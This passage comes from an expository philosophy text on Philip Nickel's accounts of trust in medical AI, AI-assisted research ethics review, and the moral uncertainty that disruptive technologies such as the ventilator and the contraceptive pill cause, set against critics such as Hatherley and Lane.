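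The main reason for giving the program this authority would be that it makes fewer mistakes than the doctor. Following Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma, Nickel accepts that this can be a good reason even if the doctor cannot see how the program works. He also allows practical reasons, such as lower costs or more consistent decisions across a ward, and mixed ones, such as making it easier to compare treatments in research. The practical reasons seem more doubtful, since a saving for the hospital does not always benefit the patient. Hatherley warns that managers could use such systems to standardise decisions and leave doctors less able to act in their patients' interests. Nickel's list of reasons does not by itself rule this out, though his requirement that the program respect fairness and well-being would exclude the worst cases.

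Doctors can learn the same reasons by helping to design the system, from training or a hospital's technology coordinator, or from the screen itself. Nickel points out that a percentage suggests a statistical comparison with similar patients, while colours and labels such as "high" suggest that practical considerations also played a part. In the invented case, red means only that a patient is among the top 20, so the colour depends partly on how many nurses the hospital employs. A doctor who does not know this may think an amber patient is safe.

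Nickel also warns against confusing the explanation of one result with a reason for trusting the program. A doctor may find it helpful to learn that a score is high because the patient has been admitted three times this year, but this does not show that the program's scores are generally right. Doctors can also have good grounds for giving a program authority before they have seen explanations of any of its results.

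*Is the authority properly limited?* Nickel discusses three ways authority can spread. In function creep, an organisation uses a tool for a new purpose, as when managers use the readmission program to rate individual doctors. Automation bias is the tendency to trust automated results too much. Clinicians sometimes start from a computer's diagnosis and do not revise it enough when it is wrong. Deskilling is the loss of abilities that need practice. Opaque programs can make it worse, because people learn little from a program's mistake if they cannot find out why it happened.

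Nickel brings up the rating of doctors under both of the last two questions, which are separate issues. If the hospital announces the practice, doctors will know about it, but the program may still be doing something nobody has tested it for.

Nickel also relies partly on these questions to answer the worry that AI will displace doctors. Authority passes to AI one task at a time, so people can ask the questions about each task. He concedes that AI might take over every task and that something valuable in the relationship between doctor and patient might still disappear. In 2022 he expected that doctors would remain important as researchers and managers of care, and that for some time patients would trust AI mainly through the physicians who use it. These continuing roles do not quite address Hatherley's concern about what happens to trust when doctors no longer make the judgments patients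 came to them for.

### Pencil sharpeners and developers

In the thesis, one of Hatherley's objections is that the normative expectations in Nickel's account are too weak to distinguish trust from reliance. People think an automatic pencil sharpener ought to sharpen pencils, but that does not mean they trust it to do so.

Nickel has a good reply, because his definition requires giving discretion as well as having expectations. A pencil sharpener does not settle any question that its owner would otherwise have to decide, so the owner gives it no discretion. A blood pressure monitor would be a better counterexample, because its reading does answer a question, doctors expect the reading to be correct, and a great deal may depend on it. Nickel could say that the monitor only supplies evidence and leaves the judgment to the doctor, but he extends his account to factual questions, and a percentage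 risk of readmission also looks like evidence. He could instead accept that doctors trust the monitor, as he accepted in 2013 that drivers trust their cars. Hatherley would presumably take that as proof that the concept has become too broad.

The other objection is that discretionary trust is only trust in AI's developers and regulators. Nickel describes the reductive view as a way of translating the moral content of statements about trust in AI into statements about people and institutions, but he denies that this makes trust in AI unreal. Hatherley sees no difference between this translation and admitting that "trust in AI" is just trust in developers.

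This goes too far as a reading of Nickel. He says he leaves open whether trust in AI reduces to trust in people, and sketches the reductive view to show it is a workable option. In the abstract on PhilPeople, he gives his purpose as "to avoid committing to an account of trust in AI applications themselves". So Hatherley is right that the paper does not establish an irreducible kind of trust in AI, but Nickel did not set out to do so. Leaving the question open is also a retreat from his 2013 view of drivers and their cars.

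The paper's distinction between judging a program and judging its makers offers a further reply. Suppose a hospital changes the way it records diagnoses, and a doctor stops going by the readmission score until someone has tested it again. The doctor may think as highly of the engineers as before. The doctor's attitude to the program has changed in a way that a statement about the engineers does not capture, even if they are the only ones anybody could blame. Hatherley could call this a change in reliance. The two sides would then seem to agree on nearly all the facts about the doctor, the program and the engineers, and to differ over which of those facts to call "trust".

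Hatherley follows Ryan in arguing that talk of trust in AI makes it easier for hospitals and AI companies to deny responsibility, and adds that patients will be reluctant to trust doctors who seem unaccountable. Nickel doubts that the word "trust" has much of this effect. He suggests that responsibility for AI is hard to assign mostly because so many people help design, deploy and maintain it. Neither Hatherley nor Nickel cites evidence on how the word affects people's judgments of blame, which would be needed to settle the matter.

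Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, treats the dispute as a choice about which concept of trust would be most useful. If everyone shared a concept and knew what they were doing, it would matter little whether that concept covered machines. But in practice people use the word in different ways, and Viehoff points out that the narrow concept limits people's ability to *distrust* machines, a drawback its defenders had overlooked. For example, a nurse who says "I don't trust that monitor" seems to be making a reasonable complaint.

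Viehoff also classifies Nickel differently from Hatherley. Viehoff lists the 2007 paper among theories that require the trusted party to be an agent, and the 2022 paper among those that allow trust in things that are not agents. On this reading, doctors literally trust the program, and only blame and responsibility go to its designers. Viehoff adds that Nickel's theory is perhaps the closest in the second group to the first. The text supports both readings, since Nickel says that the program itself receives discretion and also offers a way to explain its moral importance through people.

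Nickel returned to the subject in a 2025 chapter, "Transparency and trust in behaviour change technologies", where he asks whether casual talk of trusting a fitness monitor reflects a genuine and scientifically interesting concept. He considers three arguments that it does. One applies the pragmatic test from his 2017 work on cooperation, holding that trust helps explain why and how people rely on such devices.

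### AI and research ethics committees

Research ethics committees also exercise discretion when they decide whether a study involving people may go ahead, since their rules often leave room for judgment about how much risk is acceptable. In a 2024 commentary, "The prospect of artificial-intelligence supported ethics review", Nickel argues that AI could help committees manage their workload and improve their reviews, for instance by highlighting relevant passages in an application or suggesting precedents. He thinks committees would be wiser to help develop such tools than to adopt whatever is available later.

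Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues (2025), in *Chat-IRB?*, describe in more detail what a purpose-built tool might look like. (Such a committee is called an institutional review board, or IRB, in the United States.) They would train an existing language model first on research regulations and the literature on ethics review, then on one institution's own policies and past decisions. The model could also look up documents while it worked. Before using it, the board would compare its results with human decisions on similar cases. Afterwards, the model would learn from cases in which the board disagreed with it.

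The proposal responds to some well-known problems. Different boards treat similar studies differently, many are short of staff, and they often have no searchable record of their past decisions. Porsdam Mann and colleagues would have the model check applications for missing information, recommend how thorough a review each one needs, and flag decisions that do not fit earlier ones. It would also write a preliminary report with a tentative assessment of risks and benefits, but people would still make the final decisions.

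Most of these tasks resemble the help Nickel has in mind, but assessing risks and benefits goes further. Finding a missing consent form takes little discretion, whereas judging whether a small risk to participants is worth taking is a large part of a committee's job. If members read the model's answer first, they may start from it and correct it too little, as clinicians sometimes do with a computer's diagnosis. Porsdam Mann and colleagues recognise the danger of excessive deference and recommend training, reminders that the model can be wrong, and clear rules for when human judgment takes precedence.

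*Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review*, a January 2026 paper, suggests a different order. After people have finished their review, AI could check for consistency and for ethical issues or arguments they missed, provided that the institution hosts the tool and someone has validated it. This protects members' judgment better but gives up most of the time the tools were meant to save. A committee could divide the work, with AI checking the paperwork before the meeting and commenting on the ethics only after members have reached a view. Porsdam Mann and colleagues call for pilot studies, which could compare the two orders by counting how many problems members find for themselves in each.

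## Moral uncertainty and changing values, 2020 to the present

On Nickel's theory, people who trust someone hold them to a standard, so they need some idea of what the standard is. Since 2020 Nickel has written about technologies that leave people unsure what the standard is. A family in the 1960s whose father was on a ventilator, for example, might not have known whether his doctors had a duty to keep the machine running or to turn it off.

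### The ESDiT programme

Much of this work is connected with Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDiT), a programme that studies technologies such as AI, robotics and climate engineering. According to Eindhoven University of Technology's research portal, the programme aims to understand how these technologies challenge the concepts and values people normally use in moral thinking. NWO funds it through the Gravitation scheme, its largest competitive grant. The University of Twente's page on Philip Brey, who leads the programme, gives a budget of €27 million and a count of seven universities and over sixty researchers, while Eindhoven's main website lists five partners: Eindhoven, Twente, Delft, Utrecht and Wageningen.

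The programme's dates also differ between sources. Twente lists 2020 to 2029, and the Eindhoven portal lists January 2019 to December 2028. Eindhoven's main site lists January 2019 to December 2023, which does not fit its description of a ten-year programme.

The portal's entry for *Moral uncertainty in technomoral change* (2022) lists Nickel as a project member and "project communication officer". Nine people have the second title, so it is probably a poor guide to what any of them does. The paper acknowledges the programme's grant, which also supported Nickel's discretionary account of trust in medical AI. A 2025 paper credits discussions within the programme. The first paper on moral uncertainty, which the journal received in March 2019, does not mention the programme.

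### Moral uncertainty as a harm

"Disruptive innovation" began as a business term for products that upend a market. Robert Baker, who writes on the history of medical ethics, applied the idea to morality. He calls a technology morally disruptive if it undermines established moral norms without new ones clearly taking their place.

Baker's main example is the mechanical ventilator. By the 1960s it could keep the heart and lungs working indefinitely in some patients with little or no brain function. Doctors had sworn to do everything in their power for the sick, and took this to mean preserving life. Neither they nor the families knew whether it still meant that for these patients. Organ transplants made the question more pressing, because the patient's organs could now save someone else.

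In *Disruptive Innovation and Moral Uncertainty* (2020), Nickel asks whether moral uncertainty harms the people who have it. Most people dislike being uncertain, but he argues that their distress is a response to something bad, as grief is, and not the harm itself. People who do not know their own obligations cannot properly act as moral agents, which is a serious setback to their interests. They also do not know what to expect of others or when to blame them. On the harm account, moral uncertainty is therefore always harmful.

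Nickel raises two problems for this account. Most people now accept that doctors may withdraw ventilation from a patient who will never regain brain function, and may use the organs if the family agrees. If the old norms were worth giving up, it seems odd to call the first step away from them a setback. Uncertainty can also be a careful person's response to a hard question, and it seems odd to count a virtue as a harm. Under the qualified harm account, uncertainty is therefore harmful except when it is part of a change for the better or expresses good deliberation.

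The first exception has an awkward consequence. Whether a technology changes norms for the better may depend on how people later use it, so the uncertainty would start out harmful and stop being harmful once the outcome was fixed, even though the people who were uncertain might notice no difference. Nickel also limits the second exception. A physician who reflected in 1975 on whether to permit withdrawal of ventilation may have suffered no harm. The family of a teenager hurt in a motorcycle accident was harmed, however well they deliberated, because the accident forced them to face the question. Their chance to deliberate does not cancel the harm, just as a chance to be brave does not cancel the harm of being put in deadly danger.

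Nickel favours neither account. The simple one seems stronger, at least at answering the first problem. An operation that saves a patient's life may leave them unable to walk for a month, and that month is still bad for them. Uncertainty could likewise harm the people who live through it, even if everyone is better off afterwards.

The two accounts have similar practical implications. Nickel considers the mass collection of health data, where people may not know whether they are obliged to share their records for medical research or may refuse. The harm account implies that someone should prevent, reduce or compensate for this uncertainty. The qualified account implies much the same, because nobody yet knows whether either exception applies, and a risk of harm is also a reason to act. Nickel worries, however, that enthusiasts who feel sure the data will do good will use the qualified account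 to discount other people's difficulty.

Some philosophers think people who don't know their obligations can manage by following a higher-level rule. One such rule would permit every option if each might be right or wrong. Nickel replies that philosophers disagree about these rules, so the rules are even more uncertain than the original question. Neighbours might also still blame a family that relied on one.

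### Brain death, the pill and the pregnancy test

Some technologies leave people in this position, while many others change how people live without doing so. Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022) try to explain the difference in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*. They start from a theory by Tsjalling Swierstra, Dirk Stemerding and Marianne Boenink, according to which people follow moral routines without much thought until a new technology disturbs those routines. People then argue heatedly and may settle into new routines.

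Nickel and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete, because routines can change without disruption. They imagine a world where people value chastity one year and reproductive autonomy the next, after the pill arrives. People there adjust as they might after moving from the country to the city. Disruption can also come before any routine has changed. A chip for selecting children's characteristics, for example, might unsettle people before anyone had used it. Some technologies produce several coexisting sets of norms, as Google Glass, a wearable device, did with ideas of privacy.

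They fill the gap with moral uncertainty and moral inquiry. People become unsure which values apply, or how, and find this distressing and risky. They then look for concepts and values that make sense of their situation and that others can accept. This shared search is moral inquiry, and it differs from controversy because agreement is still possible. People often cannot even say what kind of situation they are in, and they rarely face the choice between moral theories that philosophers writing about moral uncertainty often assume.

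Brain death is the clearest of the three historical cases. In 1955 the neurologist C. Miller Fisher described comatose patients for whom "we had no language". Anaesthesiologists asked Pope Pius XII for guidance in 1957, but he left the definition of death to doctors, and two American newspapers drew opposite conclusions from what he said. In 1968, after more than a decade of separate inquiries into coma, brain activity and transplants, a Harvard committee proposed criteria for brain death. These soon became authoritative, although critics thought the committee had been too concerned with obtaining organs. Nickel and colleagues use the case to show that the factual question of whether someone is dead can be hard to separate from the moral question of how to treat them, and that settling both may require a new concept.

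The contraceptive pill, which American regulators approved in 1960, shows that one technology can raise different questions for different people. Nickel and colleagues call this "differential disruption". Adolescents had to work out what they thought of casual sex, and staff at a Californian university debated whether the campus health service should supply contraceptives. Some doctors argued that a drug people took for social reasons was not a medical treatment. Many Black women distrusted birth control programmes because of slavery and coercive clinics, but also had to resist Black nationalist leaders who wanted them to have more children.

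The home pregnancy test of the late 1970s is supposed to show how much uncertainty a seemingly simple change of routine can hide. It raised the question of whether a woman or her doctor had the authority to establish that she was pregnant. Women could use the test privately at home, but buying it at a local shop exposed them to gossip, so many travelled to another town.

The evidence of uncertainty is weaker here. One man recalled sniffing a test that his wife had handed him wrapped in a bow, but he was puzzled about what the object was, not about what he ought to do. A practitioner who called in 1976 for legislation to limit these "potentially dangerous kits" does not sound uncertain.

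Nickel and colleagues also describe a case they think was not morally disruptive. Software for cheating emissions tests led to power struggles and outrage, but people did not doubt that it was wrong. This contrast is useful, but the argument needs more like it, because people had already called all three main cases revolutions and the main example of a quiet change is imaginary. To show that uncertainty explains disruption, one would also have to look at real technologies that changed morality quietly and find less uncertainty there.

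Social media are a harder case, because Nickel and colleagues make two claims that are hard to reconcile. In reply to the worry that their account is too concerned with knowledge, they insist that any disruption of moral routines involves a moment of uncertainty. But they end by suggesting that social media disrupt morality by bypassing uncertainty, because people divide into groups that no longer inquire together.

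### New values and diverging values

*A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* (Nickel 2025) accommodates such cases better. Nickel rejects what he calls the Simple Change Model, in which nearly everyone in a society replaces one set of values with another, such as chastity and fidelity with sexual freedom. Few scholars state this model outright, but Nickel thinks much work on moral progress and changing norms implicitly assumes it. He adds two other patterns of value change.

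In emergent value change, people adopt values for a new activity without giving up any they already had. Nickel's example is Jones, a teenager in Sacramento in the 1990s who discovers the Internet. Jones develops a second life online, with values such as open access and playful affiliation. Jones had no earlier values for that setting, so the new ones don't replace any. Any conflict comes later, when the online world comes into contact with the rest of society.

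In differential value change, the values of different groups change in different ways. For instance, social media users see mostly views like their own, so groups that began with moderately different values can move further apart. Nickel also returns to the pill, which is usually said to have helped Americans move from chastity to sexual freedom. For many Black Americans, who had only recently and precariously regained control over having children after slavery, the pill and forced sterilisation contributed to stigmatising Black fertility.

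This helps with the case of social media. Users may not notice their values shifting, and people become uncertain later, when they see the effects and wonder whether to regulate the algorithms or leave the platform. But it also weakens the claim that uncertainty explains disruption, because here the disruption partly causes the uncertainty.

Nickel still thinks individual experience matters, and he opposes a "Bypass Model", which explains value change by outside forces alone. Nigel Pleasants, who grew up in Britain in the 1960s and 1970s, absorbed racist and homophobic attitudes and cannot remember when he lost them. He concludes that experiences of moral change are too rare and forgettable to explain large moral changes. Nickel answers that people may forget adjustments that seemed ordinary at the time. An anthropologist who spent time in Jordan between 2009 and 2015 observed women puzzling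 over courtship and marriage in everyday conversation. Nickel adds that uncertainty can explain why a society stalls or responds arbitrarily, which outside forces alone do not easily explain. He grants that his categories need testing against historical and future cases.

### Disrupted concepts

Some of Nickel's ESDiT colleagues start from concepts instead of from what people know about their obligations. Hopster, Brey and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology*, distinguish three kinds of trouble:

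- **Gaps:** People lack a suitable concept. "Giving birth", for example, does not seem quite right for removing a baby from an artificial womb.
- **Overlaps:** More than one concept seems to apply, as when a social robot seems both alive and lifeless.
- **Misalignments:** A concept seems to fit, but using it conflicts with values people would hold on reflection. Some critics think this would happen if people treated robots as beings they can wrong.

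Gaps and overlaps easily produce the uncertainty Nickel describes, and brain death could be an example of either. Misalignments may not produce it, because people can go on using the concept without noticing a problem, and Nickel's 2022 account would tend to miss such cases. Unlike a classification of concepts, though, his account shows who has to live with the uncertainty, as with the pill.

Other work in the programme concerns which technologies count as socially disruptive. In the *Introduction* to the same 2023 book, Van de Poel, Hopster and colleagues include technologies that challenge institutions, social practices, beliefs or concepts. This is much broader than moral disruption, since a technology could upset an institution without making anyone unsure of their obligations. Hopster (2022), in *The Ethics of Disruptive Technologies*, adds that strictly speaking no technology is disruptive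 in itself, only in a particular social setting. Anderson, Hopster and Lundgren return to the definition in a 2026 paper, "Defining Socially Disruptive Technologies and Reframing the Ethical Challenges They Pose", listed by PAIR, a research centre for philosophy and AI. Nickel has been less concerned with classifying technologies than with what happens to the people who have to decide how to use them.

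### Uncertainty and healthy disagreement

Lane (2025), in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Moral Progress, and Rule Following*, objects that Nickel's 2020 and 2022 papers mistake healthy moral inquiry for disruption. Scientists with careers at stake argue fiercely and cling to their theories, which benefits science because each theory gets a proper test. Lane thinks moral inquiry works in a similar way, so nothing has necessarily gone wrong when a new technology makes people unsure and starts an argument.

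Drawing on Wittgenstein, Lane holds that people can argue productively only if they already agree, mostly without noticing, on what counts as using a concept correctly or answering a moral question well. For Lane, real disruption is the breakdown of this agreement, and the unease people feel is a symptom of it.

The best reply uses Nickel's example of the motorcycle accident. A physicist can leave a question open for twenty years, but the teenager's family may have to decide about the ventilator within days. Even if debate is good for a community, some of its members may have to act before it ends. According to the 2020 paper, the harm is that they don't know what they ought to do, and Lane's comparison with science does not show that this is harmless. The 2022 paper is more vulnerable because it defines disruption as the process of trying to close a gap in people's concepts, which comes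 close to treating the attempt to fix the problem as the problem itself.

The ventilator, also Lane's main example, does not clearly favour the deeper account. In the years before 1968, doctors held symposia, compared brain recordings and arrived at criteria most of their colleagues accepted, so inquiry was evidently still possible. Lane could answer that they settled the matter by agreeing on a new concept rather than by finding more evidence. But Nickel and his colleagues also think a solution works only if the community accepts it.

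Lane and Nickel's group disagree more clearly about prediction. Lane calls technologies "occasions" for disruption, not its causes, and doubts that anyone can anticipate the disruption. Nickel and colleagues hope that knowing who will use a technology, and who controls it, will help predict who will be uncertain and about what. They could try this with the artificial womb by writing down now which questions they expect parents, doctors and judges to face.
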